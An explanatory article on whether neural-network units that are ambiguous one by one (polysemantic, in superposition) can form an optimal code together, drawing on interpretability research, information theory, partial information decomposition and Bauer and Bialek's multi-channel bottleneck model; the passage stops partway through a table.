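# Superposition as a coding problem: can units that are ambiguous one by one form an optimal code together?

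## What are features, units and superposition?

In an artificial neural network, superposition means that a layer represents more properties of an input than it has dimensions. Some properties then have to share dimensions, so a single number inside the network can rise for several unrelated reasons. The idea comes from interpretability research, which tries to work out what a trained network computes by examining its internal state. It is also related to the older question of whether a code can be good, or even the best possible, if each of its parts is ambiguous when read alone. That question belongs to information theory, the mathematics of how much a signal can convey.

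### Features as directions

A neural network passes its input, such as an image or a piece of text, through a series of layers. Each layer produces an activation, a vector h of m numbers, where m is the layer's width. A unit, often called a neuron in the literature, is one coordinate of h.

A feature is a property of the input whose value the network represents. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, give "is written in French" and "contains a dog" as examples. Suppose there are d features with values f₁, f₂ and so on. The usual model gives each feature its own direction in the layer's m-dimensional space, and the activation is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the value of its feature:

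h = Wf = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + …

The d columns of the matrix W are the directions. In a layer of two units, let (1, 0) be the direction for French and (0, 1) the direction for dogs. A French text with no dog in it produces h = (1, 0), and a French text about a dog produces h = (1, 1).

The definition of a feature is less settled than the notation suggests. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) consider three definitions in *Toy Models of Superposition*. The first, any function of the input, seems too broad because "cat plus car" would qualify as readily as "cat". The second, any property that people understand, seems too narrow because a network might detect a chemical structure that no chemist has described. They lean towards the third, a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, but concede that it is slightly circular. The mathematics doesn't require a definition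 if the list of features is given. Nobody has such a list for a trained network, so any count of its features is an estimate.

The formula is an empirical claim, known as the linear representation hypothesis, that a network's activation on the inputs it normally receives is approximately a sum of feature directions scaled by feature values. Early support came from word embeddings, the vectors that a language model assigns to words. In 2013, Tomas Mikolov and colleagues took the vector for "king", subtracted the vector for "man", added the vector for "woman", and got a result close to the vector for "queen". The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) collects later cases from large language models, including directions that track geography and historical time, and a direction along which a linear classifier separates true statements from false ones. There is also a mechanical reason to expect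 features to be directions. A unit in the next layer starts from a weighted sum of the current layer's units, so it can pick out a feature that lies along a direction in a single step.

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) splits the linear representation hypothesis into two claims: linear representation, meaning that features enter the activation as a sum, and linear accessibility, meaning that a linear map can read them out again. The distinction matters here because a layer can have one without the other. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) treats the hypothesis as a family of hypotheses that differ over which representations count as the same. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (2025) points to known exceptions, features that take up more than one dimension. For instance, the months of the year lie on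 a circle in some language models. So h = Wf is a working approximation, though a fairly good one.

### Polysemantic units depend on the axes

Often a layer can't be read unit by unit, because some units respond to several unrelated features. Such units are called polysemantic. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, describe a neuron in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They rejected the idea that some subtle shared property explains all three, because images optimised to excite the neuron contain whiskers and eyes, furry legs and shiny car fronts as separate things. Polysemantic units make a network hard to analyse because the ambiguities multiply. When a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five, a single connection stands for 25 possible relations.

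It is tempting to treat a polysemantic unit as proof of superposition. A case with two features in two dimensions, which Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, use as an illustration, shows why that doesn't follow. Start with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), so that each unit carries one feature. Now rotate both directions by 45 degrees:

w₁ = (0.71, 0.71) and w₂ = (−0.71, 0.71)

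Each feature now affects both units. If f₁ = 3 and f₂ = 1, the units have values of about 1.41 and 2.83, and neither value corresponds to a single feature. The directions are still at right angles, since their inner product is −0.5 + 0.5 = 0, so projecting h onto w₁ and w₂ gives exactly 3 and 1. The rotation has therefore lost no information, although it has made both units polysemantic.

Polysemanticity therefore depends on which axes one reads along. Rotation doesn't change the inner products between feature directions, so a definition of superposition should refer to them. The axes can still matter, because many layers apply a nonlinear function to each unit separately. Elhage and colleagues argue that this makes features more likely to line up with units, and they call such axes a privileged basis. Word embeddings and the main data stream of a transformer, the standard architecture for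 language models, have no such axes, so there is little point in asking whether a single coordinate there makes sense.

### Overlap and recovery

Prieto and colleagues define superposition by two conditions on a set of features. Each feature's direction must overlap with the direction of at least one other feature in the set, so that their inner product is not zero. And there must be one decoder, a rule that reads feature values from the units, that recovers every feature in the set to a stated tolerance ε. They measure recovery by

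R² = 1 − (mean squared error of the reading) / (variance of the feature)

and require R² ≥ 1 − ε for each feature. A score of 1 is perfect. A decoder that ignored the layer and always guessed the feature's average would score 0. The rotated code above fails the overlap condition, however muddled its units look.

The smallest code with superposition has one unit and two features. Let w₁ = 1 and w₂ = −1, so that h = f₁ − f₂, and let each feature be either 0 or 1, independently active with probability p. Reading feature 1 directly off the unit gives −1 instead of 0 when only feature 2 is active. This error is interference, the error in reading one feature that comes from other active features with overlapping directions. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, removes it. The decoder takes the positive part of h as feature 1 and the positive part of −h as feature 2, and it is right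 unless both features are active. In that case they cancel, so h = 0 and the decoder outputs 0 for both.

Shi and colleagues calculate the score as R² = 1 − p/(1 − p). When p = 0.05, the score is about 0.95, so the two features are in superposition at a tolerance of 0.1 but not 0.01. The best linear decoder scores 0.5 for each feature, no matter how rare the features are. A claim that a layer holds certain features in superposition is therefore incomplete without the tolerance, the decoder and the distribution of the inputs.

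The example works because the two features are rarely active together. The general form of this condition is sparsity, which means that only a few features, k of them, are nonzero on any one input. There is some evidence of sparsity in large models. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on the middle layer of Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. A sparse autoencoder is a small auxiliary network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Their largest dictionary had about 34 million entries, and on average fewer than 300 were active on a given token (a word or part of a word). This evidence is limited because the training penalises active entries, which accounts for part of the sparsity, and because about 65% of the entries never became active over a sample of ten million tokens.

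Overlap can help when features tend to occur together, because their contributions can support each other. For example, in a model that Prieto and colleagues trained on word occurrences in Wikipedia text, the presence of "December" helps to reconstruct "Christmas".

Definitions of superposition in the literature differ slightly. Elhage and colleagues use the term for a layer with more features than dimensions. The two-part definition also includes two features in two dimensions at an angle of, say, 60 degrees. A linear decoder can separate these features perfectly, and there are enough dimensions for both. For a theory of limited resources, the interesting case is a layer from which a decoder can recover more features than the layer has dimensions.

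### Bits, and three things called capacity

Entropy, written H, measures information, which directions and angles don't. It is the uncertainty about a variable before anyone observes it: H = −Σ p log₂ p, summed over the variable's possible values, in bits. Sixteen equally likely items have an entropy of 4 bits, while a feature that is active on 5% of inputs has an entropy of 0.29 bits.

Mutual information is the average number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces the uncertainty about another: I(C; s) = H(s) − H(s|C), where H(s|C) is the uncertainty about s that remains once C is known. Elhage and colleagues borrow an example from neuroscience in which four shapes in four colours make sixteen items. Four on/off neurons can give each item its own binary code, with each neuron on for eight of the items. Reading one neuron narrows sixteen candidates to eight, which reduces the uncertainty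 from 4 bits to 3, so each neuron carries 1 bit, and all four together identify the item.

A channel is anything that takes in a signal and gives an output, perhaps with noise. It is ambiguous if the same output could come from several separate values of the signal, as with each neuron in the binary code. Its capacity, in the textbook sense, is the largest mutual information between input and output over all possible input probabilities. For example, an on/off wire that flips 11% of its symbols at random has a capacity of half a bit per symbol. Bauer and Bialek (2025), in *Ambiguous signals and efficient codes*, use the term a little differently, to limit the information that each channel carries about the signal under the probabilities with which the signal actually occurs.

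Writers on neural networks also use "capacity" for quantities that have nothing to do with bits. Shi and colleagues list seven meanings, and three of them are easy to confuse. Bits per channel is the limit just described. Width is the number m of dimensions in the layer. The share of a dimension that a feature receives is a geometric quantity, which Elhage and colleagues define as

Dᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (ŵᵢ · wⱼ)²

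where ŵᵢ is the direction of feature i scaled to length 1 and the sum runs over all features, including i itself. A feature at right angles to all the others has D = 1. In the one-unit code with directions 1 and −1, each feature has D = 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. The shares in a layer can never add up to more than its width.

That small code has a width of 1, and each of its two features receives half a dimension. Its unit has three possible outputs (−1, 0 and 1), so without noise it can carry at most log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. The amount it actually carries depends on the inputs. With p = 0.05, the two features together contain 0.57 bits, and the unit carries 0.55 bits of that.

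The number of units in a layer limits how much information it can carry only when there is noise or rounding. A unit that could take any real value with perfect precision could carry unlimited information. But if each unit in a layer of 512 has 256 distinguishable levels, or 8 bits, the layer can carry at most 512 × 8 = 4,096 bits, however many features it represents.

### Compromise or optimum?

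Superposition entered machine learning through the study of words with several meanings. *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy* (2016) argued that the senses of such a word lie in linear superposition within its single embedding, and separated them with sparse coding, a method that explains a vector as a sum of a few dictionary elements. In 2020, Olah and colleagues used the term for something they suspected in image networks, where features seemed to be spread over many neurons, presumably to fit more of them into a limited number of neurons. The toy models of 2022 then showed superposition in very small networks whose features the experimenters had chosen, and linked it to sparsity. Later work tried to decompose the layers of real models into features. Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* found more than 4,000 in a layer of 512 neurons in a small language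 model, including features for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text.

Most of this work treats overlap as a drawback of representing more useful features than there are dimensions. The features have to share dimensions, so they interfere with each other. On this view, a polysemantic unit is a compromise that would be less necessary in a wider layer.

Information theory suggests that units that are ambiguous one by one may form an optimal code together. Since the 1950s, neuroscientists have tried to explain the responses of nerve cells as efficient uses of limited resources. Such an explanation, which derives a code from what would be optimal under stated limits, is called a normative account. Bauer and Bialek's calculation suggests that ambiguous responses can be optimal, at least when noise is low and several limited channels read one shared signal, though they grant that ambiguity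 "might seem like evidence against optimality". A layer in superposition holds many features rather than one signal, and its limit is usually width rather than bits. The question is whether a code of ambiguous units is a compromise that a network makes for lack of room, or can be the best use of the room it has.

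## What does it mean to be informative only in aggregate?

Loosely, a population of units is informative only in aggregate if one has to read many of them together to learn much. This can mean three different things about a single unit. The unit may be ambiguous, meaning that several values of the signal fit its output. It may be weakly informative, carrying few bits alone although many units like it carry a lot together. Or it may be uninformative alone, carrying zero bits about the signal and becoming useful only in combination with other units. The third claim is much stronger than the other two because it can hold only if the units share some source of randomness.

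### Three claims about one unit

A neuron that is easy to interpret can carry less information than an ambiguous one. In the binary code for sixteen coloured shapes, each neuron carries 1 bit, even though it leaves eight candidates whatever its output. A neuron that is on only for the red square identifies the item with certainty when it is on, but it is off for the other fifteen items, so it carries only 0.34 bits on average.

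An ambiguous unit can carry most of the information needed to identify an item. If a unit has eight output levels and two of the sixteen items share each level, it carries 3 of the 4 bits. Bauer and Bialek study folded responses, which are ambiguous in this way because they rise and fall as the signal increases.

Weak information often comes from noise. Suppose the signal s has a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with variance 1, and a unit C outputs s plus Gaussian noise of variance 10. For Gaussian variables the mutual information is

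I(C; s) = ½ log₂ (variance of C / variance of C at a fixed s)

which here is ½ log₂(11/10), or about 0.07 bits. The average output rises steadily with s, so the unit blurs the signal but doesn't fold separate values together. Averaging 100 such units with independent noise cuts the noise variance to 0.1 and gives 1.73 bits.

Real neural populations differ in how well such contributions add up. *Efficient population coding of naturalistic whisker motion in the ventro-posterior medial thalamus* found that the information in a group of thalamic neurons grew roughly in proportion to the number of neurons. But according to *Synergy from Silence in a Combinatorial Neural Code* (Schneidman, Puchalla and colleagues, 2011), the cells in small groups are mildly redundant in many neural systems, meaning they repeat part of each other's information.

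The standard example of units that are uninformative alone is the exclusive or (XOR). Suppose X₁ and X₂ are two fair coin tosses, each recorded as 0 or 1, and s is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Knowing only one toss leaves s equally likely to be 0 or 1, so each toss alone carries zero bits about s. Together they determine s, so they carry 1 bit about it.

Cryptographers use this effect to split secrets. A dealer gives each participant a share, and only certain groups can recover the secret by pooling their shares. *Decision Problems in Information Theory* (2020) credits the idea to Shamir and Blakley, who introduced it independently. Rauh (2017), in *Secret Sharing and Shared Information*, calls a scheme perfect if every other group knows nothing at all about the secret, and gives an example with three participants. The secret S is one random bit. The dealer draws three more random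 bits, Y₁, Y₂ and Y₃, and hands out the shares

(Y₁, Y₂ ⊕ S), (Y₂, Y₃ ⊕ S) and (Y₃, Y₁ ⊕ S)

where ⊕ stands for XOR. Each share alone looks like two coin tosses. Any two participants can recover S, because one of them holds the Y that hides the secret in the other's share. The price is size, since each share takes 2 bits and the secret is only 1 bit long.

### Why zeros don't add up without shared randomness

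Suppose that units C₁, …, Cₙ are conditionally independent given s. This means that at a fixed s, whatever variation remains in one unit is unrelated to the variation in the others. Their joint information about s is

I(C₁, …, Cₙ; s) = H(C₁, …, Cₙ) − H(C₁, …, Cₙ | s)

Conditional independence turns the last term into the sum of the single terms H(Cᵢ | s). The term before it is at most the sum of the single entropies H(Cᵢ), because dependence between variables can only lower their joint entropy. So

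I(C₁, …, Cₙ; s) ≤ Σ [H(Cᵢ) − H(Cᵢ | s)] = Σ I(Cᵢ; s)

The information that units carry together is at most the sum of what they carry individually. If every unit carries zero bits, so does the population, regardless of its size or the decoder used.

The gap between the two sides measures how predictable the units are from each other across all signals. The four neurons of the binary code have no gap, since 4 × 1 bit is exactly the 4 bits needed to identify an item. Sixteen neurons that are each on for a different item have a gap of 1.4 bits, because their individual informations add up to 5.4 bits but they can't carry more than 4 bits together. They overlap because when one neuron is on, the rest are off.

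A noiseless code always satisfies the condition when s is the whole input, because each unit is then an exact function of s and does not vary when s is fixed. A noiseless unit that carries zero bits about s is a constant.

The XOR example escapes the bound because its units are not conditionally independent. Schneidman, Bialek and Berry (2003), in *Synergy, Redundancy, and Independence in Population Codes*, distinguish activity independence, conditional independence and information independence. The coins have activity independence, since neither predicts the other over all tosses. But at a fixed s each coin determines the other, so they lack conditional independence. They also lack information independence, which would make their joint information equal to the sum of the information each carries alone. In Rauh's scheme the shared randomness is explicit, because each Y enters two of the three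 shares.

The bound covers Bauer and Bialek's channels because the noise is independent across channels at a fixed s. Bauer and Bialek maximise information about a variable x that underlies s, and fluctuations in s at a fixed x affect every channel at once. But the channels depend on x only through s, so their joint information about x can't exceed their joint information about s, which is at most the sum of what each carries about s on its own. If a task needs 4 bits about s and each channel can carry 2, it needs at least two channels, and two are enough only if their information doesn't overlap. Ambiguity can help by reducing overlap, but it can't raise the joint information above the sum of the individual amounts.

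### Other features as shared noise

A layer of a trained network normally has no noise, because the same input always produces the same activation. If the signal is the whole input, the bound holds. But we usually want to read a single feature, and then anything else that changes the units' activations counts as noise. The units share this noise whenever another feature affects several of them.

Take two independent Gaussian features with variance 1, and two units:

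h₁ = f₁ + f₂ + noise

h₂ = f₁ − f₂ + noise

Each unit has independent noise of variance 0.01. The figures here are calculated directly from the Gaussian formula, not taken from published results. The variance of h₁ is 2.01, or 1.01 when f₁ is fixed, so h₁ carries ½ log₂(2.01/1.01), or about 0.50 bits, about f₁, and h₂ carries the same amount. Adding the two units cancels f₂ and leaves 2f₁ plus noise of variance 0.02. Their difference contains only f₂ and noise independent of the noise in the sum, so it adds nothing about f₁. Together the units therefore carry ½ log₂(4.02/0.02), or about 3.83 bits, nearly four times the sum of what they carry separately.

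Here f₂ serves the same role as the random bits in a split secret. Increasing its variance makes each unit alone less informative about f₁ without making the pair less informative. When f₂ has a variance of 100, each unit alone carries 0.007 bits about f₁, while the two together still carry 3.83. Gaussian features can therefore get arbitrarily close to the strict case of zero bits per unit.

The minus sign is essential because if both units were f₁ + f₂ plus noise, no combination could remove f₂, and the two together would carry 0.498 bits, compared with 0.496 for one alone. Heiney, Józsa and colleagues (2026) describe the same contrast in neurons in *Information theoretic measures of neural and behavioural coupling predict representational drift*. Two neurons with shared tuning to a second variable show high redundancy, while two with dissimilar tuning to it show high synergy, which is information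 that only their joint state carries. They reanalysed recordings from the parietal and visual cortex of mice and found that the vast majority of pairs had very little of either.

The dependence on the whole population is clearer in larger groups. If eight units each add up eight such features with plus or minus signs, and their sign patterns are orthogonal, one unit carries 0.10 bits about f₁ and all eight carry 4.82. Any seven carry only 1.49, because the other features no longer cancel when a unit is missing.

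The code with two units isn't an example of superposition, because its feature directions don't overlap. Apart from its scale and a sign, it is the orthogonal code rotated by 45 degrees. Rotating it back gives one unit with all 3.83 bits about f₁ and another with none. Whether a feature is readable only in aggregate therefore depends on the axes, just as polysemanticity does. Superposition doesn't imply aggregate-only information either. The one-unit code h = f₁ − f₂ holds two sparse features in superposition, and all the information it carries about them is in that single unit.

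The answer also depends on the signal. Although the two units are far more informative jointly than singly about one feature, their information about both features only adds. If s is the pair (f₁, f₂), only the independent noise remains once s is fixed, so the bound applies. Each unit carries 3.83 bits about the pair, and together they carry 7.65, which is exactly the sum before rounding.

### Partial information decomposition

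Comparing the joint information with the sum of the units' individual information gives a single number. *Redundancy and synergy in dual decompositions of mutual information gain* (2016) explains that this number is the difference between synergy and redundancy, which can both be present at once. If they are equal, the number is zero and the units look additive even when both are present.

Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, proposed a way to separate them, now called partial information decomposition. For two units it divides the joint information into a unique part for each unit (U₁ and U₂), a redundant part R that either unit can supply, and a synergistic part S:

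I(C₁, C₂; s) = U₁ + U₂ + R + S

I(C₁; s) = U₁ + R

I(C₂; s) = U₂ + R

For XOR, the left-hand sides are 1, 0 and 0 bits. If no part can be negative, the two zeros imply that U₁, U₂ and R are all zero, so S = 1 bit. This shows, without any further definition, that the information is purely synergistic.

In most cases, three equations can't determine the four unknowns. *Defining Unique, Redundant, and Synergistic Quantum Information* (Ericson, Wang and van Enk, 2026) illustrates the parts with a string of three bits and two sources, A and B. The first bit is redundant because both sources contain it. The second is unique because only B contains it. The third is synergistic because it is the XOR of A's other bit and B's copy of the second. These labels are right if each bit of the string is a separate signal, but not if the signal is the whole string and the bits are fair and otherwise independent.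 In that case, the labels would give A only 1 bit of information, but A carries 2, because its other bit is the XOR of the string's second and third bits.

Williams and Beer supplied the missing equation by defining redundancy. For each value of s, they calculate how much each unit reduces the surprise of that value on average, take the smaller amount, and then average over the values of s. In one of their examples, s is equally likely to be 0, 1 or 2. One unit reveals whether s is 2, and the other reveals whether it is 1. Each unit carries 0.92 bits about s, and together they carry the full 1.58 bits needed to identify it. The decomposition gives 0.58 bits of redundancy, 0.33 bits of unique information for each unit, and 0.33 bits of synergy, because confirming that s is 0 requires both units.

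Both units in that example are exact functions of s, so they are conditionally independent. The bound therefore allows synergy under this definition, as long as it doesn't exceed redundancy.

### The dispute over redundancy

The first objections to Williams and Beer's definition concerned a simple code in which two units each record a different one of two independent fair bits. Let s be the pair of bits. Whatever the value of s, reading either unit raises its probability from 1/4 to 1/2, which reduces its surprise by 1 bit. Williams and Beer's definition therefore gives 1 bit of redundancy, 1 bit of synergy and no unique information. Harder, Salge and Polani (2012), in *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information*, objected that the units supply equal amounts of different information. They proposed an identity property, which requires redundancy to equal the mutual information between the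 two units when s is a copy of them. Here that mutual information is zero, so each unit has 1 bit of unique information and there is no synergy.

The example is a two-digit binary code in which each unit is ambiguous alone, leaving two candidates, while the pair leaves one. Under Harder and colleagues' definition, none of the information is redundant or synergistic, while under Williams and Beer's, all of it is one or the other. Harder and colleagues' objection seems right for a question about efficiency, since neither unit repeats anything the other supplies.

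Researchers have not agreed on a replacement for Williams and Beer's measure of redundancy. *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (Liardi, Down and colleagues, 2026) counts at least 19 approaches. It also records an objection by Bertschinger and colleagues, who noticed that Williams and Beer's redundancy can fall when the signal gains detail. They later proposed a measure that satisfies more of the properties checked in the review than any other, but it works only for two sources, and critics say it overstates redundancy.

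With three units, the identity property can force a part to be negative. Rauh considers three bits, each of which is the XOR of the other two, and takes all three as the signal. Together they contain 2 bits of information. Unit 1 gives X₁, and so do units 2 and 3 together, so these two sources share 1 bit. The same holds for X₂ and X₃. Any two of the bits are independent, so by the identity property no two units share any information, and the three shared amounts count as separate parts. They already add up to 3 bits, so some other part has to be −1 bit or lower. Rauh suspects that the framework is incomplete and lacks terms for higher-order redundancy.

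*Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* (Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues, 2025) proves, without assuming the identity property, that no decomposition can combine three features of ordinary information theory: the parts are never negative, relabelling the values changes nothing, and a chain rule lets one add up information about a compound signal one component at a time. Liardi and colleagues point out that this conflict arises even with two units. Researchers disagree about which feature to give up. Finn and Lizier keep the chain rule and interpret negative parts as misinformation, while Chicharro would let the labels matter. *The Whole Is Less than the Sum of Parts* (2025) instead attributes the conflict to the assumption that information divides into disjoint parts that sum to the total, and argues that synergy among several variables is incompatible with that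 assumption.

The number of parts in the decomposition grows from 4 for two units to 18 for three and 166 for four, so in practice nobody can fully decompose a layer of hundreds of units. Heiney and colleagues worked with pairs, so their analysis could not detect a dependence that appears only among three or more units.

Even for pairs of units, the amount of synergy found in a brain or a trained network depends on the chosen measure. For the sum-and-difference code, two measures differ by 0.50 bits. Barrett's measure for Gaussian variables sets redundancy equal to the smaller of the two amounts of information that the units carry individually. Liardi and colleagues note that, for two units and a single feature, it agrees with the measures of Williams and Beer, Harder and colleagues, and Bertschinger and colleagues. Barrett's measure gives 0.50 bits of redundancy about f₁, no unique information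 and 3.33 bits of synergy. Goodwell and Kumar modified it so that uncorrelated units have no redundancy. Since h₁ and h₂ are uncorrelated, their version gives 0.50 bits of unique information to each unit and 2.83 bits of synergy. In both cases, the joint information exceeds the sum of the individual amounts by 2.83 bits, because calculating this difference requires no definition of redundancy.

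## Can individually ambiguous channels be an optimal code?

Bauer and Bialek (2025) studied several limited channels that read one shared signal, and found that individually ambiguous channels can form an optimal code when noise is low. A set that includes ambiguous channels can convey as much about a variable behind the signal as a set of only unambiguous channels. It does so with fewer bits, because the ambiguous channels repeat less of what the others carry. The model extends the information bottleneck, an older method for a single channel.

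### The information bottleneck

A code with too few bits to keep everything needs a rule for what to discard. In rate distortion theory, the classical theory of lossy compression, the user supplies this rule as a distortion function, which scores how bad it is to replace one value with another. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, objected that nobody knows the right function for a signal such as speech, and that choosing one arbitrarily means choosing arbitrarily which features matter. They instead used a second variable to specify what matters. If the words matter in a speech recording, this variable is the transcript, which has far lower entropy than the sound wave. A good code for the sound then keeps as much information about the transcript as possible.

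Let s be the signal, x the relevant variable and C the output of the channel. The method looks for the noisy rule from s to C that maximises

I(C; x) − λ I(C; s)

The first term is the relevant information that the code keeps. The second subtracts λ for every bit that C carries about the signal, whether or not the bit is relevant. When λ is large, the best code ignores the signal, and as λ approaches zero, the best code becomes arbitrarily detailed. Varying λ traces a curve that gives the most that any channel could convey about x for each number of bits it carries about s. I(C; x) can't exceed either the number of bits that C carries about s or I(s; x), the relevant information available in the signal.

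Tishby and colleagues also derived the form of the best rule, which tends to give two values of the signal the same output if they imply nearly the same thing about x. Merging values that imply different things loses more information about x, because no later stage can separate them again. A folded response merges such values, so it looks like a mistake for a single channel. It can make sense only if another channel distinguishes the merged values.

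### Two switches instead of three

The fruit fly embryo provides a simple case of this. Early in development, four gap genes produce proteins whose concentrations vary along the length of the embryo and together specify a cell's position to within about 1% of that length. In *Trading bits in the readout from a genetic network*, Bauer, Petkova and colleagues (2020) asked how precisely cells must measure these concentrations to use this information. Cells measure them through enhancers, stretches of DNA that the proteins bind to, and estimates of an enhancer's capacity range from 1 to 3 bits.

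The concentration of one of the proteins, Hunchback, carries about 2.1 bits of information about position. A switch that registers only whether the concentration is above a threshold captures at most 0.92 bits, and two switches with different thresholds capture 1.4 bits. To capture all the information, a cell has to distinguish eight or nine concentration levels, which is about 3 bits of precision. Distinguishing eight levels requires seven thresholds, although three binary digits are enough to number the levels.

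Bauer and colleagues trace the excess to redundancy and illustrate this with a four-level measurement. Two on/off elements can reproduce the measurement exactly, but only if one of them is not monotone, meaning that its response changes direction as the concentration rises. If all the elements are monotone, three are needed. The table shows one code of each kind.

| Level of concentration | Two elements, one folded | Three thresholds |
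|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 0 0 | 0 0 0 |
| 2 | 0 1 | 1 0 0 |
| 3 | 1 1 | 1 1 0 |
| 4 (highest) | 1 0 | 1 1 1 |

The second element of the folded pair turns on and then off, so when it is on, the level could be 2 or 3. If the four levels are equally likely, each element carries 1 bit, and together they carry exactly the 2 bits needed. The three thresholds carry 0.81, 1 and 0.81 bits, a total of 2.62, of which 0.62 are redundant. This redundancy grows with precision. For eight equally likely levels, the seven thresholds carry a total of 5.62 bits to convey 3.

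Monotone channels with independent noise always carry overlapping information. Suppose the average outputs of two such channels both rise with the signal. When one output is high, the signal is probably high, so the other output is probably high too. This correlation means that the outputs share information. Inverting one channel makes the correlation negative but doesn't remove it. The overlap can vanish only if at least one channel's average output rises over part of the signal's range and falls over another part.

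A cell could produce a folded response if a protein activated a gene at low concentrations and repressed it at high ones. Without such a mechanism, the cell would need more switches. Bauer and colleagues cite evidence that Hunchback activates genes at some enhancer sites and represses them at others. This makes the mechanism plausible but does not show that the embryo uses folded responses to save capacity.

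### One continuous channel

Bauer and Bialek (2022) then derived a formula for a single channel with graded output in *How accurately must cells measure the concentrations of signaling molecules?* Suppose that C is a smooth function of s plus Gaussian noise. When x is fixed, C still varies because the signal s fluctuates and the channel adds its own noise. Let z be the signal-to-noise ratio, defined as the variance in C due to s divided by the variance due to the channel's noise. z is high when the response is steep or the channel adds little noise.

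If noise is small compared with the full range of the signal, the response is nearly a straight line over the stretch in which s is uncertain. The two variances then simply add, and the Gaussian formula for information gives

I(C; x) = I(s; x) − ½ log₂(1 + 1/z)

I(C; s) = I(s; x) + ½ log₂ z

The best value of z at a price λ is (1 − λ)/λ. Substituting it gives the curve of best possible channels:

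I(C; x) = I(s; x) + ½ log₂(1 − λ)

I(C; s) = I(s; x) + ½ log₂((1 − λ)/λ)

The formula depends on the system only through the available information I(s; x), so the shape of the response doesn't matter. Any invertible response will do, provided that the channel's noise keeps z at its best value everywhere. The channel needs disproportionately more bits to convey the last fractions of a bit. If the signal contains 5 bits about x, a channel needs 4.21 bits to convey 4 of them, 5 bits to convey 4.5, and 6.37 bits to convey 4.9, and no finite channel conveys all 5.

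Bauer and Bialek compared this curve with numerical solutions of the bottleneck problem for the fly's gap genes, taken singly, in some pairs and all together. The amount of available information varied by up to about 2.5 bits between these cases. When they shifted each solution by the amount available in that case, the solutions fell close to the predicted curve, most closely for the four genes together, where noise is lowest. This is good support for the formula for one channel, but it doesn't test what happens when several limited channels have to carry the information together.

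### Several channels, one signal

In the 2025 model, K channels read the same signal s, each with its own independent noise and its own price λᵢ. The quantity to maximise is

I(C₁, …, C_K; x) − Σ λᵢ I(Cᵢ; s)

The objective counts the benefit for all channels together but applies the penalty to each channel separately. If two channels carry the same bit about s, the objective penalizes it twice, while the second copy adds little to what the channels convey about x. The objective has no term that directly favors ambiguity.

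One can derive the solution in a few steps. For each channel, define zᵢ as before. Since the channels have independent noise, their precisions add, so the whole set is equivalent to one channel with

Z = z₁ + z₂ + … + z_K

This step assumes that the outputs together leave no doubt about the part of the range that the signal is in, so that the only remaining error is a small one around the correct value. Under that assumption, the joint information is

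I(C₁, …, C_K; x) = I(s; x) − ½ log₂(1 + 1/Z)

The cost of each channel is

I(Cᵢ; s) = I(s; x) + ½ log₂ zᵢ − ρᵢ

where ρᵢ is a deficit that is zero for an invertible response and positive for a folded one. The deficit depends on the shape of the response and not on zᵢ, so it has no effect on the choice of zᵢ. Setting the derivative with respect to each zᵢ to zero gives

zᵢ = λᵢ Z(1 + Z)

Adding this up over the channels, and writing Λ for the sum of the prices, gives Z = (1 − Λ)/Λ. The results are then

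zᵢ = λᵢ(1 − Λ)/Λ²

I(C₁, …, C_K; x) = I(s; x) + ½ log₂(1 − Λ)

I(Cᵢ; s) = I(s; x) + ½ log₂[λᵢ(1 − Λ)/Λ²] − ρᵢ

With one invertible channel, these reduce to the 2022 formulas. When each channel has a fixed limit and channel i's limit rises slightly, λᵢ is the share of each extra bit that becomes information about x.

The deficit lowers the number of bits a channel needs, but it does not appear in the formula for what the channels convey together. A folded channel therefore needs less capacity than an invertible one for the same joint performance, as long as the other channels can resolve its ambiguity.

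### Why two branches save one bit

The deficit is the uncertainty about the branch that remains, on average, after one sees the output of that channel alone:

ρᵢ = H(branch | Cᵢ)

If a response rises over half of the signal's range and falls back over the other half, every output has two candidate signals. When the two are equally likely, the uncertainty about the signal is log 2, or 1 bit. With four equally likely candidates, it is log 4, or 2 bits. The uncertainty is smaller when the candidates are not equally likely. For example, if one of two candidates is nine times as likely as the other at every output, the uncertainty is only 0.47 bits.

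Folding a channel's response loses information about which branch the signal is on but makes the channel more precise within each branch. For example, if a signal is uniformly distributed from 0 to 1, and a channel's output also runs from 0 to 1 with a fixed amount of noise, an invertible response has a slope of 1. A response with two branches covers the output range twice, so its slope is 2, and a response with four branches has a slope of 4. All three channels have the same output range and noise, and they carry the same number of bits about the signal. But within a branch, the two-branch channel locates the signal twice as finely as the invertible one, and the four-branch channel locates it four times as finely.

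Counting branches is less ambiguous than counting folds. "Two folds" could mean three branches, as in a curve with two turning points, or four, as in a strip of paper folded in half twice. With n equally likely branches, the deficit is log₂ n bits.

### What four bits cost

Suppose the signal contains 5 bits about x and two channels, each with the same limit, should together convey 4 of them. The figures below are calculated from the formulas and do not come from the paper. To meet the target, ½ log₂(1 − Λ) must equal −1, so Λ = 3/4 and Z = 1/3.

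If both channels are invertible, they share Z equally, so each has z = 1/6. Each channel must then carry 5 + ½ log₂(1/6), or 3.71 bits, which makes 7.42 bits in total.

If the second channel has two branches, its slope is twice as steep at the same number of bits, so its z is four times the first channel's. The two values must add up to 1/3, so they are 1/15 and 4/15. Each channel carries 3.05 bits, and the total falls to 6.09. With four branches, the ratio of the z values is 16, the first channel's z is 1/51, and each channel carries 2.16 bits.

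| Code | Bits per channel | Total bits | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One invertible channel with enough capacity | 4.21 | 4.21 | none |
| Two invertible channels | 3.71 | 7.42 | 3.21 |
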